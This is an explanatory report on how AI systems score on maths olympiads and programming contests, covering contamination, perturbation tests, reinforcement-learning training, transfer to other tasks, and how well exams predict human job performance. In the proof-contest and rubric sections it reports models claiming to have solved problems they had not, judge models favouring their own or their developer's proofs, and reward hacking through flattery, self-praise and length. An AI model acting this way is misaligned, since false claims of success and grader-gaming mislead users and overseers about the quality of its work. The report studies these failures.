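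No model reached 40 percent of the marks. GPT-5 scored highest with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal, but it came out after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before, was second with 13.3. OpenAI's o3 scored 7, and the other three scored 6 or less. These marks are for selected proofs. One grader who looked through some of the unselected ones estimated that the models would have scored below 10 percent without selection.

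On the same exam, the unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google scored 35. Publicly available models had presumably also trained on decades of published olympiad solutions, so having seen past exams can't fully explain a gold medal. More training on proofs or better use of computing time might explain the gap. With Huang and Yang's loop of checking and revising, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five problems, which suggests that better use of computing time can raise scores a lot without more training.

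### The US olympiad in 2025 and 2026

The clearest record of progress comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through the AIME and other contests. Like the IMO, it has six proof problems worth 7 points each. MathArena's researchers have graded models on two editions of the contest.

| Contest | Model | When the model came out | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
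| March 2025 | o1-pro | Before the contest | 3% |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Before the contest | 5% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About the time of the contest | 25% |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Two months after | 30% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The month before | 47% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The month before | 74% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | The same month | 95% |
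| March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The month after | 98% |

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, started testing models within hours of the 2025 problems' release. All six models in the first batch scored below 5 percent, although leading models were then matching top human contestants on the AIME. In the full study, only one of the 168 proofs from the seven weakest models got full marks.

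Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 said it could not give a rigorous solution.

Some of the mistakes seem to come from training on final answers. Developers often reward a model for putting the correct answer in a marked box, where a program can find it. Many models put an answer in a box even when the problem only asked for a proof. On Problem 5, which asks for all whole numbers with a certain property, a model called QwQ worked out that every even number qualifies but boxed only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which often produces the right number on the AIME but doesn't prove that the pattern holds in every case.

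Petrov and colleagues later added newer models, and the best four scored between 19 and 30 percent. Most of their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Epoch AI had argued in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems, and that minor improvements might be enough. Google's Deep Think later did well on the USAMO and the IMO, and Epoch AI thought these results realised the potential it had described.

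A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent on the 2026 contest, or about 40 points out of 42, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's report on its second year. The report puts the best 2025 score by a model released before that year's contest at just below 5 percent. But Petrov and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 percent, was also available before the 2025 problems became public. The rise is very large from either starting point. The two contests may have differed in difficulty, but hardly by enough to account for it.

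### Three models as a jury

Human experts did all the official marking in 2025. When Petrov and colleagues tried using models as graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 consistently marked the proofs too high, by up to a factor of 22. A third model, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but gave solutions from OpenAI, its developer, 41 percent more points.

For the 2026 contest MathArena designed a procedure to reduce these biases:

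1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and people correct it. Most of the drafts needed substantial changes.
2. Gemini rewrites every proof in one standard format without changing the mathematics, so that the judges are less influenced by style.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each mark the proof out of 7, and can run code to check calculations.
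4. If their marks are close, the lowest one stands, because model judges tend to be generous. If not, each judge reads all three assessments and marks again, and the lowest of the new marks stands.
5. People review every solution.

The human reviewers were less thorough on the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra. On these, they assumed that the three judges had together found every relevant error, and mainly checked that similar errors lost similar marks.

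The jury's final marks were within about one percentage point of the human-reviewed marks for each of the three models in the table below. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the only judge, but the other two judges were much less reliable.

| Who marked | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 95% | 74% | 47% |
| Jury of three models | 95% | 74% | 46% |
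| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 96% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 96% | 74% | 47% |

Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 percentage points, or 8 points out of 42, and Claude overrated its own by 12 percentage points. The human reviewers had read the judges' explanations, so their marks weren't fully independent. But all three judges agreed on GPT-5.4's near-perfect score, so it doesn't depend on a favourable judge.

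For the 2025 Putnam, MathArena had the contest's own graders mark the AI systems' solutions. The graders knew that AI systems had written the solutions, but not which system had written each one. The open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run in a harness, scored 86 percent, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

### What the rise rules out

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came out before the 2026 USAMO, so they can't have memorised its problems. GPT-5.4 almost certainly hasn't memorised them either, because developers need much longer than a few weeks to work new data into a model. The case is a little weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. Similar problems may have been online already, as with AIME 2025, but it is hard to believe they could raise a score on a paper of long proofs from 25 percent to 95 percent.

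Using new problems does not rule out practice on the same type of problem. The 2025 failures suggested that models had been trained to give numerical answers and were now being asked for proofs, and developers then had a year to train them on proofs. By the 2025 IMO, Balunovic and colleagues were already seeing models put fewer answers in needless boxes. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is consistent with models having become better at reasoning in general, but also with their having become much better at olympiad proofs and little else.

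Testing models on another kind of new problem helps to separate these two explanations. Each month, MathArena turns the abstracts of recent mathematics papers into questions with a single definite answer, and discards any that a model could answer from earlier work. GPT-5.4 answered 67 percent of these questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 74 percent. The questions are about research results, which are far from school mathematics, so the models' skill is not confined to olympiad problems. However, they are still short, fully stated mathematics questions with answers that a program can check.

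### How little six problems can show

A contest with six problems is a very small sample. Suppose a system can solve 60 percent of olympiad problems, and its chance is the same on each. The probability that it solves at least five of six is

$$6(0.6)^5(0.4) + (0.6)^6 \approx 0.187 + 0.047 = 0.233.$$

It would therefore match the 2025 gold medallists in about 23 percent of contests, although it fails on 40 percent of problems. If four companies each entered such a system and their results were independent, at least one could announce five solved problems about 65 percent of the time.

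Real contests mix easy and hard problems, which makes the result somewhat less random. If the system's chances were 95 percent on two problems, 60 percent on two and 25 percent on the last two, the average would still be 60 percent, but the probability of solving at least five would fall to about 17 percent. Adding a second contest reduces the randomness more, since with twelve problems of equal difficulty the system would solve at least ten only about 8 percent of the time.

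Running the model again on the same paper doesn't have the same effect. MathArena calculates its margin of error as

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $p$ is the score and $N$ is the number of answers, counting all four attempts at each problem. For a score of 60 percent on six problems, $N$ is 24 and the margin is about 20 percentage points. But the formula treats the four attempts as independent. If a model tends to solve a problem every time or never, four attempts reveal little more than one. $N$ is then effectively 6, and the margin is about 39 points.

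The same reasoning applies to the 24 accepted solutions that Claude Opus 5 wrote for the 2026 IMO. They are strong evidence that the model reliably solves those six problems, but as evidence about olympiad problems in general, they are closer to six observations than to 24. A system that always solved 60 percent of such problems and never solved the rest would have about a 5 percent chance of solving all six, and would then solve them again on every repeat. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore recommends using proof contests to track the progress of the field rather than to compare models. A rise from 5 or 25 percent to 95 percent is far too large to be chance, but the three-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

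### Changing the problem

Altering existing problems is another way to detect recall, and it doesn't require waiting for a new contest. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school word problems into templates and generates many versions of each by changing details such as the numbers. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that simple alterations, such as a new value or an added clause, could reduce accuracy by more than 60 percent. These results are dated, since they come from 2024 models. They also mix two weaknesses, because a model that fails when the numbers change may have memorised the answer, while one that fails because of an extra clause may only be easily distracted.

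In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues applied the idea to competition problems in MATH-Perturb. It compares simple changes with hard ones, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes. The comparison is useful because memorised answers and memorised methods need different tests. If the original method still works after a change, a model that memorised only the answer will fail, but one that memorised the method will pass. To detect a memorised method, the change has to make that method fail. Balunovic and colleagues argue that even then, altered problems remain close to the originals, whereas a new contest requires new ideas.

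Some newer models withstand many alterations well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) distorted the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 and 47 percent for two smaller open models. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though some of that may reflect refusals to answer. All the models did fairly well when the distortion replaced words with synonyms.

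This is good evidence that the best models don't depend on the exact wording, but only weak evidence against recall, because most of the distortions change how a problem is presented without changing its answer. A model that can work out the original problem can still remember its solution. The problems also come from AIME 2024, where MathArena found inflated scores.

A drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) found that simulated typing errors reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points. The study attributes the drop to misspellings disrupting how models divide text into tokens. If so, the drop reflects difficulty reading the problems more than reliance on memory. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which GPT-5.2 solved an olympiad-style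 problem every time in its original wording but only 60 percent of the time after a rephrasing that kept the meaning. But this was a single problem that the organisers presented as an example of a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

The most suggestive result comes from programming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of 684 short programs from a public test, first with the original inputs and then with altered ones. GPT-5.2 was right 99 percent of the time on the originals and about 80 percent on the altered versions. Remembering the original answers doesn't help with the altered versions, because the correct output changes with the input. The altered versions may also have been harder, since some changes make a program crash. But two much weaker models lost less than two percentage points each, which would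 be odd if difficulty were the main cause of GPT-5.2's drop. GPT-5.2 probably recalled some answers, but it would have scored far below 80 percent if it had relied on recall alone.

In another kind of alteration, MathArena researchers take a theorem from the abstract of a recent paper, change it into a false statement that contradicts the original, and ask a model to try to prove it. A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent on the USAMO but 38 percent on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent. Only GPT-5.5 did well, with 72 percent.

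The instruction to prove the statement is somewhat leading, and the researchers deliberately avoided asking models to "prove or disprove" it. But olympiads give the same hint, since the statements they ask contestants to prove are true. A model that has practised on thousands of such problems has never been penalised for assuming this. In research, nobody has checked the statement beforehand, and a colleague can waste days on a convincing proof of something false.

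## How contest skill is trained and whether it transfers

A habit like assuming every statement is true comes from training. Training may also determine whether a model that learns to win contests gets better at anything else. The standard training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Learning from checked answers

One round of this training has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because a language model picks each token partly at random.
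2. A program checks each solution, either by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running its code on tests. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the better-than-average solutions become more probable and the others less probable.

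For step 3, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use the formula

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for solution $i$ and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. $A_i$ is called the advantage, and it sets the direction and strength of the push that the solution gets in step 4.

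Suppose a model writes four solutions and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct solution would have an advantage of only about +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

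When problems are hard, many groups of attempts give no training signal because every attempt has the same result. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, all eight attempts will have the same result in 43 percent of groups. At 5 percent, the figure is 66 percent. A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

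Contests readily provide this supply. Organisers have already written problems at many levels of difficulty, along with tests and reference solutions, and a computer can check an attempt in seconds or minutes. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, mostly automatically, from online platforms and two decades of contests. But only about 4,000 had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and the researchers dropped several hundred of those because checking took too long.

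Most jobs have no hidden tests for checking the work. A manager who asks for a market analysis may find out a year later whether the forecast was right, but by then many other things will have affected sales. She also can't try 16 versions of the analysis to see which works best. Experts can write checks for some kinds of work, as Mehta and colleagues had them do for programming tasks, but someone has to pay for the checks on every task.

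### A gold medal through specialisation

Ficek and his colleagues at Nvidia measured how much each stage of training adds to a contest score. They started with Nemotron-3-Nano, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, and tested it on the 2025 IOI, where the maximum was 600 points and gold required 438.3.

| Stage | Score on IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Original model, single attempts | 130 |
| After imitating a stronger model's solutions | 280 |
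| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of refinement while answering | 468 |

The imitation stage is called supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions to the contest problems, and the researchers trained the small model to reproduce them token by token. This stage added 150 of the 161 points that the small model gained from training.

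In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems at every step, and a program earned a reward only if it got full marks. This stage raised the model's score by just 11 points. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already strong and because a single reward gives little guidance for a solution that may run to 255,000 tokens. When they skipped imitation and applied reinforcement learning to the original model, its score rose by only about 19 points in 30 steps.

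The largest gain after imitation came from a refinement procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the software groups similar ones and submits ten that differ. The grader returns the points for each subtask. In the next round, the model receives these scores and some of the best programs, and tries to earn the missing points. Five rounds use all 50 submissions the IOI allows. The average score rose from 360.6 after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth. A much larger model, with 550 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning specific to programming, reached 502.

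The researchers then built a version of the larger model for the 2026 IOI, using the 2025 problems as a practice exam. They switched to a better teacher, GLM-5.2, and had the model write 1,000 programs per problem in the last round. They stored its parameters at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times faster but somewhat less accurate. They ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time, internet and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human score was 498.27.

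The IOI didn't supervise this run, which used up to 760 GPUs (the chips that run AI models). Ficek and colleagues caution against reading it as a comparison at equal resources. Five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72. The lowest scored 495, just under the best student's score, so the final round of 1,000 programs probably wasn't decisive.

This experiment shows that a developer can reach a medal score by specialising. The added training consisted of contest problems, and GenCorrect depends on a grader that marks submissions after every round. Ficek and colleagues report results only for programming contests and caution that their findings may not generalise beyond them. A medal alone therefore doesn't prove that a system is generally capable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He gave the example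 of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours to become the best at it. We wouldn't assume that this student also has unusually good judgement about how to design large software systems.

Evidence from two cases suggests that a system can win medals without being specialised. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 66 percent on single attempts at the 2025 IOI problems, while the larger Nvidia model, a specialist that learned much of its skill by imitating GLM-5.2, reached 59 percent. Both of the teacher models may have seen the 2025 problems in training, since Ficek and colleagues could remove them only from their own data. For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI built a specialised system called o1-ioi, with extra training on code and a hand-designed procedure for choosing submissions. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, OpenAI's later general model, o3, did better.

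### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on one kind of problem and measuring it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that many that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by imitation often lost some.

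Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and another learned only from a reward for correct answers. The table shows average scores in percent, with four tests in each row.

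| Kind of test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and factual questions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 where this one has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning led to similar scores in mathematics but very different scores on everyday tasks. Imitation changed the model's behaviour much more, even where mathematics was irrelevant. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens, while imitation had changed the ranking of 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation. This makes sense because reinforcement learning adjusts the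 probabilities of solutions the model wrote itself, whereas imitation forces it to adopt another model's style.

In Nvidia's experiment, nearly all of the gain from training came from imitation, the method that damaged other abilities in Huan's experiment. Nobody has reported whether Nvidia's contest model got worse at writing emails, but its medal-level score is no reason to think it got better.

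The gains from reinforcement learning also need careful interpretation. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The result for everyday tasks is 29 percent, but it would be about 5 percent without one conversation test, on which the base model had scored only 10. The score on one planning test rose from 10.7 to over 65 after either kind of training, although none of the training problems were about planning. Probably the model could already do much of what the test required, and the training taught it to work through a question and give a usable answer.

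Newer experiments support this explanation, at least for small models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts per run. One run used competition mathematics with an automatic check. Another used ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score whole responses.

| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
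|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training transferred to programming, improving it as much as chat training did. But chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest problems. If almost any sensible reward raises scores, the model is probably learning something fairly basic about how to use abilities it already had. Most of the gains on checkable tasks also came within the first 1,000 prompts. On open-ended requests, mathematics training helped a good deal but left the model far behind the one trained on chat, and a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better. Transfer was therefore weakest on tasks whose answers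 can't be checked, which matter most for jobs.

Transfer also depends on the subject of the training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models separately on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, and calculated statistical bounds on their accuracy in the other three fields. The bounds improved on the base model for nine of the 12 pairs of training and test fields. Training on mathematics transferred best, with gains in all three other fields, while training on database queries made performance in mathematics worse.

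In the most job-like experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 realistic software tasks written by experts. The researchers work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In most tasks, the model had to change an existing program according to a written request. The reward was the share of hidden checks it passed, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit also solves the problem of silent groups, because a program that passes six of 12 checks ranks above one that passes three.

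The model improved on all six outside benchmarks that Surge AI ran. Its score on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent, and it completed five of 20 very large building tasks, up from one. Before training, a typical failed attempt at DeepSWE passed 86 percent of the required tests. The model had missed a requirement, broken an existing feature, or tested only the cases its code already handled. It avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Surge AI has an interest in this result and ran each benchmark only once, but the improvement across benchmarks is too large to be due to chance.

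Employers would value these habits, but contests give little opportunity to learn them, because a contestant writes a short program from scratch and has no older features to break. The same group had earlier found that training a model on simulated office work, with no programming tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. Training on work-like tasks can therefore help with other work-like tasks. None of these experiments tests whether training on contest problems helps a model do a whole job.

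### OpenAI's claim about proofs

OpenAI answered the objection that most work has no automatic check by saying that its 2025 IMO model had learned to write proofs "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei wrote this in the announcement reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

OpenAI published the proofs but has disclosed much less about how the model learned to write them. Brown gave no technical details of the new general-purpose techniques, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei said early progress on hard-to-verify tasks had persuaded the team to continue, but he didn't say what the tasks were or how the company had scored them. Brown said the system used several agents working in parallel, but that he probably couldn't go into much detail about how. He also said the team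 had avoided Lean because its priority was general reasoning, and Wei said in Scientific American that they chose general methods "in the hope" that these would work beyond mathematics. Both remarks are evidence of what the team intended.

The missing information matters because the claim could be true in two very different ways. OpenAI may have found a training method that works wherever a competent person can recognise good work. Or it may have found a method that could in principle be applied anywhere but worked here because each step of a proof either follows or doesn't, even if no program checks it. A medal in mathematics is equally likely in both cases, so to tell them apart OpenAI would need to show that the same training produced similar gains in something like legal advice or business planning.

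Nvidia's entry in the 2026 IMO is better documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained one version of a large model by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems, using another language model to judge the proofs and provide the reward. The team trained a second version by imitation and combined both with the original. The system used no tools or formal checking. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems.

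Developers therefore don't need an automatic check or a secret method to train a model to write proofs. This supports the narrower part of OpenAI's claim but not the wider part, since Nvidia's system was specialised for proofs.

Its mistakes also show a risk of using models as judges. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official score. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". If different models overlook the same faults, adding more of them to the jury won't help much, and training a model on their verdicts won't teach it to avoid those faults.

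### Rubrics and model graders

For work with no single correct answer, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good response should contain. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. A response that does the first and last gets a reward of 0.7. After that, training proceeds as it does for mathematics.

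In principle, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to any work for which someone can write down what they want. In practice, the model learns to satisfy the grader, which isn't quite the same as doing good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models can get higher scores through flattery, self-praise and length. These tricks are harder to detect than code that cheats on its tests.

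Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how serious the problem is. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models re-mark its responses. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that all three leading models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on the medical questions during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

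The weak grader often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required point. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. Better graders should reduce this problem, and graders have improved quickly. As another partial remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the rubric during training so that the model can't learn a fixed template.

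A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even after the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its responses, while judges who compared overall quality preferred those of the original model. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A client who receives a report is like the second group of judges, because a false statement will bother her even if no criterion covers it.

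## What exams and contests predict, in people and in AI systems

Exams for people leave a lot out too, and employers rely on them anyway. When a law firm hires a graduate who has passed the bar exam, it hasn't tested whether she will remember what a client told her the day before, or ask when an instruction makes no sense. The firm assumes that she will, and it is usually right. We need to know why this assumption holds for people before we can judge whether it holds for an AI system with the same score.

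### Olympiad scores and mathematical careers

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. They also recorded who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is also an honour.

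After adjusting for country and year, they found that each extra point at the IMO was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A complete solution is worth seven points, so solving one more problem was associated with about a 7 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate. Overall, 22 percent of participants earned one. Points on harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on easier ones.

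Gold medallists with a mathematics doctorate were also fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. Only about ten participants (0.2 percent) won one, so this figure is much less certain than the results for publications. In later work, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang conclude that olympiads can be powerful tools for finding future innovators in science and technology.

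So when David White meets a gold medallist and concludes that they are very good at mathematics, he is probably right. But Agarwal and Gaule measured success only in mathematics, so their results don't show whether the medallists who went into industry were good at their jobs.

They also point out that research, unlike the IMO, requires people to form concepts and hypotheses. Medallists presumably learn much of this during their doctorates, so a medal partly predicts what a young person will go on to learn. A released model usually has fixed parameters and doesn't keep learning in this way, although its developer may train a better successor.

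Even among people, the same score can predict different things. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same IMO score. Worse universities and the need to earn money probably explain much of this. Agarwal and Gaule doubt that contestants from poorer countries reach the same score with less underlying ability by training harder, because rich countries have better training camps. That explanation is much more plausible for AI systems, because Nvidia's specialised model reached a medal score after training on more than a million worked solutions.

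### Ability tests and job performance

For ordinary jobs, the evidence comes from personnel psychology, where researchers measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between people's scores and ratings of their work. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51, which was the standard figure for two decades.

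Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that many of the old estimates were too high. The table shows some of the changes, from their 2023 paper *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (every applicant gets the same questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
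| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (the applicant does a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Most of the dispute is about range restriction. If a company hires only applicants who score above 80 on a test, its employees will have similar scores, so the scores will barely correlate with their performance, even if the test would have separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Sackett and colleagues argue that the correlations from these studies needed little or no adjustment but had received a large one.

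A later meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people in 153 samples, and estimated the correlation at 0.22. Other psychologists reject the downward revision. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that Sackett and colleagues left out the range correction and mixed simple jobs with complex ones, for which ability tests predict better. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) proposes careful corrections for every method instead of no corrections. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (September 2025).

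For this report, the range of estimates matters more than which one is right. Someone who scores above the median on an ability test has a 67 percent chance of also being above the median at work if the test's validity is 0.51, 60 percent if it is 0.31 and 57 percent if it is 0.22, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Ability tests are useful to a company that hires hundreds of people, but they predict fairly little about how any one person will perform.

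Sackett and colleagues also note that the best predictors tend to be specific to the job. Employers predict performance better, on average, by sampling the work than by measuring a general trait. If this is true of people, it is a reason to test AI systems on samples of professional work too.

### What exams leave untested

A lawyer can't do her job without remembering what a client told her yesterday, but none of these studies would detect that. Applicants hardly differ in this ability, so its measured correlation with job performance would be close to zero. Exam setters also leave such abilities out, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help to rank anyone.

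A person's exam result is informative because people who can solve hard problems can nearly always also do many things the exam doesn't measure, such as follow a conversation, learn from yesterday's mistake and notice when they are lost. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that tests designed for people depend on assumptions about human cognition that may not hold for a language model.

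Suppose that a job requires two abilities, solving well-posed problems and keeping track of a long project, and that the exam tests only the first. Here are 100 imaginary people and 100 imaginary AI systems:

| | Both abilities | Only problem solving | Only keeping track | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| AI systems | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

In each group, 50 pass the exam. Of those who pass, 40 of the people (80 percent) can do the job, compared with ten of the AI systems (20 percent). The exam measured problem solving perfectly in both groups. The results differ because the two abilities usually occur together in these people but are unrelated in these systems.

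A milder version of the problem may be more realistic. Three models might score 60, 80 and 95 on the exam and complete 5, 10 and 20 percent of long projects. The exam would have excellent predictive validity among these models, because it ranks them perfectly. But if people who score 95 complete nearly all of their projects, an employer who expects the same of the best model will greatly overestimate it. So even if scores on different tests rise together across models, a model's score may not mean what it would mean in a person.

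Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, stated the hidden assumption formally. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of all the interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. Someone might believe, for example, that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if

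$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A keystone is a set of questions that no person answers correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A few questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one haiku is enough to catch the mistake. A language model's possible interpretations form a different set. If that set includes misunderstandings that no person has, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Its high score then predicts only that it will do well on similar questions.

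Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94 percent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, and failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write or edit one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

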